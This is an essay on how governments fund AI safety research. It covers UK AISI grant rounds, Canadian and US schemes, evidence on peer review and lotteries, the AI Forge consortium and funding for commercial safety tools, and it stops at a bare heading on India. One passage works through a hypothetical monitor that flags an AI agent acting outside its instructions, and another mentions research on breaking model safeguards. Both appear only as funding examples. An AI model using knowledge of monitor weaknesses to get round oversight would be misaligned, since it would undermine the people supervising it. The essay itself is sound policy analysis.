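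It is too early to judge the research. A one-year project that began soon after the February announcement will finish in early 2027. Each team must then send AISI a final report on its findings, deliverables and impact, which AISI will check against the agreed outcomes. AISI does not commit in its guidance to publishing these reports. Publishing them would cost little and would preserve negative results, which researchers seldom write up for journals.

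### The second round that did not open

When ministers announced the awards, they said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated this to applicants, and its *Our priority research areas* gave the same season. The project's website later said AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes, but gave no dates or budget for them.

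AISI's notice gives no reason for the change, but staff departures are one plausible cause. Irving left to found Resolution, the alignment non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. More of the team's researchers joined them. These departures would have made it hard to repeat a round that gives every shortlisted applicant four weeks with a specialist. Neither AISI nor Resolution has linked the departures to the change, and AISI did not close the team. AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* includes a post leading alignment work on the risks of AI agents.

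Lack of money is another possible cause. The extra £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 package came too late for a summer round, and HM Treasury did not mention academic grants among the purposes of the money. AISI could still spend some of it on grants.

Resolution doesn't fill the gap for universities. Its base grant of $108 million is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's first round, but it plans to spend the money mainly on its own research and says only that it may explore making grants to others in the future. It also doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, a group that includes many of the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers whom university grants support. Its founders acknowledge that competing for experienced researchers could reduce opportunities for people who need mentoring.

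If the lost second round had followed the timetable of the first, it would have opened in late July 2026 and announced awards in February 2027, just as the first one-year projects were ending. A group could have applied for a continuation and kept its staff. Without that round, a group that won an award in February 2026 might take four months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, who would start in June on a one-year contract and have to begin looking for another job around the end of the year, halfway through the project. If the researcher leaves and new money arrives six months later, the group has to spend another four months recruiting and perhaps three training the new person, so a six-month gap in funding leads to the loss of 13 months of work from that post. These durations are assumptions, but principal investigators will recognise the pattern.

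The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out had spent four weeks improving their proposals with expert help, and some had presumably come close to winning funding. A second round would have let them try again with little extra work. Some researchers want to reuse proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether applicants AISI had rejected in earlier schemes could resubmit the same application.

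A funder can protect continuity without promising every group more money by setting aside part of its budget for renewals before the first round begins. If the Alignment Project had kept back a quarter of its £27 million, it could have funded about 45 projects at first instead of 60, then given 15 of them a second year at the average award. This is often worthwhile for basic research, since the second year of a successful project is usually more productive than the first year of the next-ranked proposal. It is less suitable when the aim is to find out how many new researchers are interested.

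### Other academic schemes in Britain, Canada and the United States

AISI's first grant programme, Systemic Safety, was smaller and more conventional. It funded research on protecting the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, courts and power networks, rather than on making the models themselves safer. The government announced £8.5 million for it in May 2024 and opened a first phase of about £4 million that October.

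Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review of grant applications for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 for awards of up to £200,000. Using existing funders gave AISI a large pool of reviewers and a tested procedure, while still letting it make the final choice of the research it wanted.

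| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 (about 13%) | 82 (about 27%) |
| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | At most 7.5% | At most 6.7% |
| Award | About £450,000 on average | Up to £200,000 |
| Who could lead a project | Organisations in any country | UK organisations, with up to 30% of the money going abroad |
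| Help with the full proposal | Four weeks with a research sponsor | None of this kind |

The Systemic Safety projects tended to have more obvious users than alignment theory does. The science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, leads a project on AI in high-hazard industries. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. A team at Oxford led by Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi is studying how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer. Some of the other projects are close to philosophy, such as Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's work at Oxford on how an AI system should handle choices in which neither option is better.

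The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) designed the first phase of its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* partly to find out what a planned second phase of larger grants should fund. The main success criteria were to identify promising directions for the second phase and to give researchers a shared understanding of the field. Those are reasonable aims for a small exploratory programme. With these aims, however, the first phase could succeed without any finding that made a hospital or power network safer, and most of its value depends on the second phase taking place.

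The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 and offered quick decisions. Its £5 million was enough for 25 awards of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants would get a first answer within two to four weeks, then have about two weeks to develop the full application and wait four weeks for a decision. The whole process would take eight to ten weeks, roughly as fast as Open Philanthropy's call of the same year. A public body can therefore plan to be as quick as a donor when the awards are small and one institution makes the decision. The Alignment Project planned an almost equally short timetable, although it had larger awards and more than a dozen partners.

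Canada joined the UK's Alignment Project, a grant competition, and funded Canadian projects through it. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support. The first year's grants total C$660,000 and two full years would cost C$1.32 million, so the announced C$1 million must include more than the first year's cash.

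Each Canadian award is worth roughly £90,000 a year, a fifth of the Alignment Project's average. Some recipients may be able to do more with this money because they already have long-term support. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of the four awards went to its fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A researcher with a chair can start a new line of work on a one-year grant without risking their salary. CIFAR continued the programme five weeks later, announcing more than C$1 million for research on the social and technical challenges of AI safety.

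In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The programme had $20 million for basic research on machine-learning systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. NSF announced a first set of awards worth $10.9 million that autumn. Applications were due in May 2023 and January 2024, and the call set no later deadlines. Safety researchers can still apply to NSF's general computing programmes, but their proposals compete with those on every other topic in the field.

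All three countries have thus treated AI safety grants as special initiatives, which are quick to launch and easy to announce. But such initiatives tend to end when the money runs out or when their partners or organisers leave, and a university deciding whether to create a permanent post in AI safety needs to know that researchers will still be able to apply for funding in five years.

### How well reviewers choose

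Every scheme described here relies on experts to pick the best proposals. Research on how well they do this comes mostly from medicine, where the American NIH has scored applications in a standard way for decades.

Reviewers often disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers score 25 real cancer research proposals using a copy of the NIH procedure. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no closer than their scores for different proposals, so the result depended more on who read a proposal than on what was in it. Reviewers who listed more weaknesses in a proposal also scored it lower, but different reviewers saw different weaknesses and gave different scores for a similar number of them.

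Reviewers' scores carry some information about a grant's results. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated, on average, with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer very high-impact publications and 14% fewer later patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha accounted for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the scores reflected more than the applicants' reputations.

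The two findings are compatible. Pier and colleagues used only proposals that the NIH had funded, either at once or after revision, so all 25 were good and differed little in quality. Li and Agha studied a much wider range of proposals, and enough of them to detect small average differences. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the Li and Agha data, keeping only the grants that scored in the best fifth of applications. Within that group, scores were poor predictors of which grants would be most productive.

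That matters for AI safety because grant applications in the field have low success rates. With 7.5% of applications funded, reviewers have to separate excellent proposals from very good ones, which is the part of the task they do worst. None of these studies includes AI safety research, where the problem may be worse because researchers agree less on what good work looks like and citations are a doubtful measure of whether research has made a system safer.

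More reviewers help, up to a point. Suppose the correlation between two reviewers' scores is *r*. The correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of *k* reviewers is then

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers would have a correlation of 0.43, and those of two groups of ten would reach 0.71. In a scheme like Systemic Safety, with 300 applications and 150 reviewers, each reviewer would read six applications if every application got three reviews, and twenty if it got ten. Few funders could persuade busy experts to read twenty. Funders would do better to collect two or three reviews of every application and seek extra reviews for those near the cut-off.

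Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove a bias they share, so ten cautious reviewers will reject an unfamiliar idea more reliably than three. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals and found that highly novel ones received lower scores. One remedy is to let a single enthusiastic reviewer protect a proposal from rejection. Another is to let a programme director choose, as some mission programmes do.

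In a partial lottery, experts remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random, because reviewers' judgement has limits. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas, and the British Academy began a trial for its small research grants in 2022. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed Explorer applicants for *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020) and found that 63% favoured the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. AISI reserved the right to use partial randomisation when drawing up the Systemic Safety shortlist.

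In the Alignment Project's final stage, for example, a draw could work by having the panel fund the 30 shortlisted proposals it was surest of and reject the weakest 21. It might then pick 30 winners at random from the remaining 50, giving each a 60% chance. A draw can't favour a well-known university or an adviser's colleague. Because chance alone separates the winners from the losers, comparing the two groups later also gives the funder unusually good evidence of what the grants achieved.

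There are good objections to awarding grants by lottery. A minister may find it hard to defend a random choice when a project fails, and a draw wastes reviewers' knowledge if they can tell which proposals are better. A draw might also fund six alignment projects on one question and none on another, though a funder can address this by drawing separately within each research area. Lotteries work best for small and medium awards with many good applicants, and are hard to justify for a £1 million project that only two or three groups could carry out.

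### What applications cost

Applying for grants takes up researchers' time. If each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project took ten days, applicants spent 8,000 days in total, or about 133 days for every award. At an assumed £300 a day, that time would cost £2.4 million, or 9% of the money the fund awarded. Most of this cost falls on universities and doesn't appear in the funder's accounts.

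Ten days is an assumption, and the two-stage design probably reduced the true figure. If the short expression of interest took three days and each of the 101 full proposals took another 20, the total would be 4,420 days, or 74 per award. On the same assumptions, a single-stage competition with full proposals from all 800 applicants would have taken 18,400 days. This saving is the best argument for a short first form, even though most applicants are then rejected on the basis of a few paragraphs.

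Full proposals can take much longer than 20 days. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (*On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, 2013) surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical research funder and found that a proposal took 34 working days on average. The 3,727 proposals submitted in 2012 therefore took about 550 working years, and about four in five failed. Lead researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed.

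Small grants take more of applicants' time for each pound awarded. If each application took ten days, applicants to Systemic Safety spent 150 days per award, only slightly more than applicants to the Alignment Project. But Systemic Safety's awards were worth at most £200,000, so applicants spent at least 75 days for every £100,000 won, compared with about 30 in the Alignment Project. A funder that offers small grants should therefore ask for much less paperwork or invite a limited number of applications.

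*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) concludes that when a funder supports only a small share of applicants, the effort wasted on proposals can be as large as the scientific value of the funded research. Some of the effort behind losing proposals is still useful, since writing a proposal can clarify an idea and some rejected proposals are funded elsewhere. In the paper's model, applicants compete by polishing their proposals, and each has to polish more because the others do. Partial lotteries reduce this incentive because a proposal only has to be good enough to enter the draw. Funding people based on their past work also reduces it, because they do not need to write a detailed plan.

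### Long awards to people or short awards to projects

Most of the grants above pay for a project that the applicant describes in advance. Funders can instead fund a researcher for several years and let them decide what to study.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy, with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary NIH grants. In the period studied, a Howard Hughes appointment lasted five years and the first renewal was lenient. Scientists who lost the appointment received money for about two more years to wind down or find other support. The NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for defined projects. The study weighted the groups so that their earlier careers were similar.

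The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. An increase in both successes and failures is what one would expect if long awards that tolerate failure encourage people to take risks.

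The study can't prove that the length of the awards caused the difference. Hughes also gives more money and prestige, and its selectors may have spotted promise that didn't yet show in candidates' publications. Hughes investigators were already among the best in their fields, so a long award to an average researcher may achieve much less.

Few AI safety researchers have a long record in the field, so choosing by record would favour the few who do, or people who are famous for something else. Time may also be short. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, before a five-year award given today would end. If they are right, funders should care less about building careers and more about moving capable people onto the problem at once.

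However, that argument doesn't favour one-year projects. A researcher with a one-year grant may spend several months of it hiring and applying for the next one. A three-year person-based award with permission to change direction at any time wastes less of the available time and adapts better when a new model makes the original plan obsolete. The drawback is that funders can support fewer lines of work. At £200,000 a year, a three-year award costs £600,000, so £27 million would support 45 researchers instead of 60 projects. Funders could sensibly use short, small grants to try out people who are new to AI safety, then offer the best of them a long award based on what they did with the first.

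### What a government gets from academic grants, and what it gives up

The clearest benefit of academic grants is open publication. Systemic Safety let researchers keep their intellectual property, but required them to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and to release any software under an open-source licence. A regulator, a small company or a university abroad can then use the work without asking permission. Open publication of alignment research nearly always serves the public, because a safety method helps only if the companies that build powerful models adopt it. But some security research, such as a study of how to break a model's safeguards, can also help attackers. Funders of such research should settle before the award who will decide whether to publish it.

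Grants also bring new researchers into the field. Resolution's founders describe the shortage of experienced researchers as one of the limits on how much money the field can use. Offering an existing alignment researcher a better salary doesn't ease that shortage, but a grant to an economist or a physicist may. The Alignment Project attracted applicants from 466 institutions in about six weeks, so the number of interested academics is not the main constraint. Whether they stay depends on the next grant, so the missing second round is a bigger loss than its budget alone.

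Academic grants let researchers test ideas that may fail, which is valuable because most current ideas about alignment probably will. A company under contract has a reason to choose a method that will pass the acceptance test, while an academic with a grant can try a less likely one and report that it didn't work without having to return the money. Funders weaken this freedom when they tie payments to tight milestones or treat a change of plan as a breach.

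The main drawback of academic grants is slow delivery. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening its call to announcing awards, and its projects last a year by default, so final reports will arrive at least 18 months after the call opened. Work that depends on the details of one model may be out of date by then. Academic schemes should mostly fund theory, measurement methods and experiments that others can repeat on newer models, because these will keep more of their value.

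Academic researchers also have weak ties to the people who might use their results. Universities promote them for publications and rarely reward them for spending months helping an engineer apply a method. The Health and Safety Executive's project avoids this problem because the regulator that needs the answer is doing the research. A cheaper option is to fund a short period of practical work after a project has produced a promising result. Requiring every theorist to name an industrial partner at the start would mostly produce letters of support from companies that don't intend to use the work.

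Accountability is harder to fix. An auditor can check whether a university spent £450,000 on the agreed staff and computing, sent its reports on time and published its software, but not whether the knowledge was worth the money. Often the researchers can't tell either until years later. Adding monthly reports doesn't help, because they only improve the evidence about spending. A funder can learn more by asking independent experts, two or three years after a round ends, to identify the few projects that changed what other researchers or developers do, and to judge the whole round by those.

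## Funding prototypes built by universities and companies together

Governments fund collaborative prototypes to test laboratory results on realistic systems, with potential users involved from the start. Ordinary academic grants mostly don't involve these users.

### What a prototype is for

Suppose a university group has written a monitor that raises an alert when an AI agent does something outside its instructions. In laboratory tests, the monitor wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary actions, a good result for a research paper. A freight company then lets the group run it alongside the agent that books its lorries. That agent takes 10,000 actions a day, so at the same error rate the monitor raises about 100 false alerts a day. If a dispatcher needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take more than eight hours a day, and the company would have to hire someone just to do them.

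The group might now rank the alerts, have the dispatcher check only the 20 most serious, and measure how many real failures this misses. If no approach works, the company has lost a few months of part-time effort instead of the cost of a finished product.

The dispatcher in the trial must be a real one, because a researcher playing the part knows what the monitor is meant to detect and has no lorries waiting to be sent out. When a tool's natural user is the company that trains the model, that company's engineers should run the trial.

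At the end of the project, the funder should ask for working software, the test results and a comparison with whatever the user does today. Teams tend to leave out the comparison, but without it nobody can tell whether a new monitor works better than a simple rule such as "ask a person before spending more than £5,000".

### How AI Forge works

AI Forge is the American government's main scheme for joint work on AI safety and security by universities and frontier companies. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing and standards body that is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such a programme in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.

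The topics came out of a workshop in January 2026. According to DARPA, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed there on the most important problems. The first list had 15 challenges, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance. (GovSignals is the company that runs the programme's online platform.)

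Frequent revision keeps the list current, but it also means the list will change about twice during a one-year project. The first list had separate challenges on poisoned training data and on systems that keep learning after deployment, and neither has its own heading in the second. A team working on a dropped topic may produce good results that the agencies no longer want. DARPA could reduce this risk by telling teams at the award which agency still wants the answer, and by letting them adjust their plans when the list changes.

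In June 2026 DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe their abilities and interests, and DARPA reports nearly 130 responses. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* now counts 129 participating institutions. It also sets out how a university gets from membership to an award:

1. Riverside Research, a non-profit that administers the competition, sends the call for proposals to the members.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
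3. A Governing Council chooses some of the teams for Pitch Day, where the lead researcher or a co-leader presents the project.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

GovSignals adds that a university can join without an existing federal contract, so institutions that have never worked for the defence department can take part. A new call should follow about every six months, and losing teams can resubmit a revised idea if it fits the new list.

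DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) advertised awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several expected each year. The first cycle then capped each award at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. If a university charges overhead at 50% of direct costs, a full award leaves $1 million for the project. At plausible American salaries, that could pay for three postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students, one software engineer and a fifth of the lead researcher's time, the minimum the rules require. Teams estimate their computing needs separately from the main budget.

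Twelve months is short if the university still has to recruit a team of that size, so the rules favour groups that already employ the right people. This suits building a prototype, but it makes AI Forge a poor way to bring newcomers into the field.

#### One abstract per university

Limiting each member to one abstract keeps the council's work manageable. Its 129 members can submit at most 129 abstracts in a cycle, whereas the UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. Much of the selection therefore happens inside the universities. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows how this began at one of them, where the research office collected information from staff across the campus for the single response that DARPA allowed.

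Limiting the number of proposals from each university saves the government work, but DARPA doesn't see the ideas that lose the internal competition. A university may put forward its best-known professor or the team its research office knows best. The limit is also the same for a university with thirty strong AI groups as for one with two. Researchers at large universities can partly get around it by joining another university's team, which doesn't count against their own university's limit. A funder that copies the limit could ask each university to report how many teams competed internally and who chose between them.

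#### No winners or results so far

AI Forge's first cycle has closed. GovSignals lists no winners, and its counters show no active projects or published outcomes. It gives 23 October 2026 as the date for the next timetable. Even a project that started in December 2026 would not give its final demonstration until December 2027, so for now the only evidence from AI Forge is about its design.

It's also unclear how close the projects will come to prototypes. DARPA describes the work as fundamental research, and the rules allow but don't require teams to include a company. A team could meet the rules by using a frontier model through the cloud and showing its method to the council, even if no operator had tried it. DARPA wants the programme to give companies a path to invest in these problems, but the published process ends with the demonstration. A team whose monitor works will still need somebody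 to maintain it and money to connect it to a real agency's systems.

### British projects for trustworthy and responsible AI

Britain used a two-stage process to fund tools that help businesses trust the AI they use. In June 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the main public research funders, announced £2 million for 42 feasibility studies, whose teams could then compete for a further £19 million. In February 2024 the government said the £19 million would support 21 projects. Innovate UK, UKRI's agency for business innovation, ran the scheme through BridgeAI, a programme for industries that have been slow to adopt AI, including farming, construction and transport.

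The average feasibility study cost about £48,000 and the average second-stage project about £900,000. The first stage therefore paid for itself if it stopped three full projects that would have failed. A few months of work on a small budget can show that a company's data are unusable or that the intended customer doesn't care about the problem, either of which would be expensive to discover later.

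Feasibility studies don't suit every idea, though. About eight months passed between the two announcements. A small company that has to keep two engineers during such a wait, at £5,000 a month each, spends £80,000, which is more than the first award was worth. A funder can shorten the gap by fixing the date of the second decision in advance and letting teams apply while they finish their studies. It should also expect some optimism in the feasibility reports, since the teams writing them hope to win the larger award.

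Responsible AI UK, a £31 million programme led from the University of Southampton, chose fewer and larger projects. In May 2024 it announced three "keystone" projects worth about £3.5 million each:

- PROBabLE Futures, led by Northumbria University, studies AI systems that give the police and courts probabilities, such as the chance that a face matches a photograph, and how people should use these uncertain outputs.
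- PHAWM, led by the University of Glasgow, develops tools with which people who have no training in AI can check a system for harms. Seven universities take part, with 23 partner organisations.
- AdSoLve, led by Queen Mary University of London, looks at the weaknesses of language models in medical and legal settings and at ways of testing for them.

The sums are nearly four times the average second-stage award in the trustworthy-AI scheme, and they pay for different work. Police forces and hospitals take a long time to agree to a trial, and researchers need to see how staff use a system before they can improve it. A 12-month project could spend most of its time getting permission. But a large project that chose its model or its users badly at the start could continue with them for several years. A stage-gate review after the first year would limit that loss if the reviewers could move money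 between the partners.

The announcements for both schemes listed the funding amounts and partners. To judge whether the money was well spent, a funder needs to know how many partner organisations still used a tool a year after the project ended and what they changed because of it. One scheme had 21 projects and the other had three, so one official could find this out by telephone in a few weeks.

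### How partners form a consortium

A lead partner signs the agreement with the funder, collects the reports and is responsible for the whole project. In the American model, the lead university receives all the money and passes some of it to the other partners through subawards, contracts that bind them to the government's conditions. AI Forge has one more layer because the lead university is a subcontractor of Riverside Research. This saves DARPA from negotiating with every winner, but an auditor tracing money to a partner's payroll has to go through three agreements.

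Innovate UK usually pays each partner directly. The partners also sign a collaboration agreement, which says who does what, who owns the results, who may publish and what happens if somebody leaves. They should sign it before work starts, because once a prototype looks valuable, each partner has an incentive to dispute what was said earlier.

Companies in these schemes normally pay part of their own costs. In a typical Innovate UK competition for industrial research, a small company can recover up to 70% of its costs and a large one up to 50%. Universities recover their eligible costs in full, but can account for only about 30% of the project's costs. The table applies these terms to a £1 million project.

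| Partner | Cost of its work | Public grant | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | £300,000 | £300,000 | £0 |
| Small company | £450,000 | £315,000 | £135,000 |
| Large company | £250,000 | £125,000 | £125,000 |
| Total | £1,000,000 | £740,000 | £260,000 |

A company's contribution to a project is evidence that it wants the result, but the evidence is weaker if the contribution consists of hours its staff would have worked anyway. Requiring companies to share costs also pushes projects towards work that is profitable for them. A company can justify spending £125,000 on a monitor that prevents expensive mistakes, but would struggle to justify spending it on a test that might show regulators its product is unsafe. The funder should pay the full cost of projects to develop such tests or find a different partner, such as a regulator or a customer.

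### Where consortia fail

Some partners join for the money. A company may add its name to a proposal because the grant pays for two engineers, then put them on something else, and a university may add a company because the rules favor proposals with industrial partners. A funder can't detect either case from a letter of support. It learns more by asking for the name of the person who will run the trial, the number of days they will spend on it and the date the researchers will get access to the system. If the researchers don't have access by month three, the funder should be able to stop the partner's payments and let the team look for a replacement.

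Contracts often take a long time to agree. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract containing government conditions within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms held them up, giving intellectual property rights and limits on publication as examples. Each further subaward adds to the delay. If the lead university signs on time but needs another 90 days to agree a subaward with a second university, the second has nine months left of a 12-month project. AI Forge advises teams to have their subcontracting procedures ready in advance. Smaller institutions can start from standard texts such as the Lambert toolkit, which contains model agreements published by the UK's Intellectual Property Office, including some for consortia.

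Bruneel, D'Este and Salter (2010) surveyed companies that had worked with British universities for *Investigating the factors that diminish the barriers to university–industry collaboration*. Companies with more experience of joint research reported fewer problems from the two sides' different aims, and those that trusted their partners also reported fewer disputes over ownership and administration. This makes it harder to fund new partnerships, because the pairs most likely to work well already know each other. A short first project, the size of the British feasibility studies, lets new partners find out at low cost whether they can work together.

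Adding partners can make a project less productive. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate their work and reported fewer results. Part of the difference may come from the kind of problem that attracts many partners. Still, a review panel shouldn't score a proposal higher for listing many institutions, and a project with seven universities should have a paid manager.

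A working prototype may never be used because the engineer who championed it changes jobs, the company switches to a new model, or the purchasing department has never heard of the project. Funders can't prevent all of this, but they can hold back perhaps a tenth of the budget for the months after the demonstration. In a $1.5 million project, that $150,000 would pay an engineer for most of a year to adapt the software for the first user. The team would get the money only if a user asked for this work, so the funder would spend nothing more if the demonstration interested nobody.

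### Evidence from publicly funded collaboration

Most evaluations of joint research measure patents, jobs or sales. The following studies are not about AI safety, but they are relevant to whether funding changes what universities and companies do.

*Can Grants to Consortia Spur Innovation and Science-Industry Collaboration?* (Bruhn and McKenzie, 2019) has the strongest design. It studies a Polish programme that gave matching grants to groups of companies and research institutions. The programme funded proposals that reviewers scored above a cut-off. Groups just above and just below the cut-off were almost equally good, so later differences between them probably came from the grant. Winners collaborated more and produced more patent applications and scientific publications, which suggests that many consortia would not have gone ahead without public money. The method works only near the cut-off,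 so it provides little evidence about the very best proposals, which may have found funding elsewhere.

*Knowledge to money* (Vanino, Roper and Becker, 2019) compared British companies that took part in projects funded by the research councils between 2004 and 2016 with similar companies that did not. The participants' turnover and employment grew about 6% more in the first three years and over 20% more in six. Smaller and less productive companies gained most. The comparison can't account for every difference between companies, though. Those that seek out a university may have more ambitious managers than others of the same size and industry, and might have grown faster anyway.

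University partners seem to increase the economic return on collaborative research grants. The consultancy PACEC (2011) evaluated the collaborative research programmes of Innovate UK's predecessor and estimated that each pound of grant produced £6.71 for the economy. The figure was £9.67 for projects with at least two academic partners and £4.22 for projects with none. These estimates rest largely on what participants reported and expected to earn, and grant recipients have reasons to be optimistic. The gap between the two kinds of project is more informative than either figure if their participants were about equally optimistic.

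Results also depend on who the consortium's members are. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) analysed government-sponsored research consortia in Japan. The consortia raised their members' research productivity most when the members could learn a lot from each other and when the research was basic. They did somewhat worse when the members sold competing products. Frontier AI companies compete directly, so this finding supports DARPA's decision to limit AI Forge to "pre-competitive" problems, which come before any product. The finding also suggests that a frontier company and a customer from another industry will share more with each other than two frontier companies would.

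For designers of an AI safety scheme, the Polish evidence that funding led to activity that would not otherwise have happened matters more than the growth figures, because a tool that helps a company release its model faster may raise revenue without making the model safer.

### Letting future users choose the projects

Experts choose most academic grants on scientific merit. For prototypes, there is a good case for including potential users in the selection. An officer who has to approve an AI system before deployment knows what evidence would be convincing, and can point out, for example, that a tool needs an internet connection that a ship doesn't have. Users who helped choose a project are also more likely to give it data and staff, and to defend it when the budget for adoption is decided.

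The people who guide these projects may steer public money to their own needs. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors of AI Forge, most of them military or intelligence bodies, but doesn't list the members of the Governing Council. Eight companies also helped to agree the first list of challenges, and DARPA said that the forum of universities, companies and government bodies would "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. DARPA also tells companies that taking part will let them help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. Companies know a great deal about verification, but they would also benefit from checks that their products pass easily.

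One of the first challenges shows how users' assumptions can settle a research question before anyone studies it. The challenge concerned AI systems that keep learning from new data in the field, and in it DARPA stated that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. Researchers could propose ways to make the learning more secure. A commander might also badly want to know whether these systems should learn in the field at all, but a team that wanted to test this had no obvious place to apply.

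A national security programme exists partly to let the armed forces steer the work, so nobody should expect AI Forge to build tools for hospitals. Military steering is a greater danger when ministers present such a programme as the country's investment in AI safety in general. A monitor built for classified networks might not help a bank or a social services department, and those users have no seat on the council.

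Another worry is who owns the idea. DARPA told universities that it would share their responses with advisers from frontier companies once those companies had joined the forum. If a university describes an unpublished method in its response, a far better equipped laboratory could try it first. Applicants can protect themselves by describing what they can do but not how, though reviewers then have less to judge.

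Splitting the decision between scientists and users would keep most of the benefit. Independent scientists could first reject technically weak proposals. Users would then rank the rest by how much they would help, and each user would have to say which of its systems it would test the prototype on. Companies could advise on feasibility but would not vote on projects that evaluate their products. The funder might also reserve a fifth of the budget for good proposals that no council member had asked for. In a cycle with five awards of $1.5 million, this would set aside one award, at a cost of at most $1.5 million if nobody used the result.

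## Funding companies to develop safety and security products

A court or ministry can rely on a working prototype only if someone writes the installation guide, fixes faults, answers users' questions and keeps the tool working when the AI models around it change. Companies are usually better placed than universities to do this, and governments pay them when the public needs a product that too few customers can afford to commission. Officials can also try a product before they pay for it, which they cannot do with basic research.

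### What changes when the output is a tool

A state government in India might have a chatbot that answers questions about welfare payments in a mixture of Hindi and English, and want a tool that finds the chatbot's mistakes before citizens do. The project needs a named buyer, the official who runs the chatbot, has money for the tool and can refuse it. This official knows things the company would otherwise learn too late, such as which servers the tool must run on and who will read its reports.

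The buyer and the company should agree an acceptance test before work starts. An independent tester might plant 40 faults in a copy of the chatbot, such as a wrong payment date or an answer that reveals another claimant's details, and tell the company about 20 of them. To pass, the tool would have to find at least 30 of the 40, including at least 14 of the secret ones, with no more than ten false alarms, and a department employee would have to run it. Without the secret faults, the company could build a tool that recognises the 20 examples it has seen and little else.

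The tool will need updates and retesting, because the chatbot's supplier may replace the underlying model six months after the tool first passes. If updates take half the time of an engineer who earns ₹12 lakh a year, they cost ₹6 lakh a year, or 6% of a ₹1 crore award. The funder could hold back ₹12 lakh for two years of updates and pay it in instalments, each after the tool passes a new version of the test.

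Governments also have to limit what they give a firm that will sell the result, because a subsidised firm can undercut its rivals. The limits tighten as a product nears sale, because the company keeps more of the benefit. Under the European Union's general rules on state aid, a government can pay the full cost of basic research, but normally only half the cost of industrial research and a quarter of the cost of experimental development, the stage closest to the market. Small firms and joint projects can receive more. Innovate UK typically pays up to 70% of a small company's costs for industrial research and up to 45% for experimental development.

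For a product with only public customers, such a limit can defeat the purpose, because the firm will have no private sales to repay its share. The government should then award a development contract through open competition and pay the full price.

### India's Safe and Trusted AI projects

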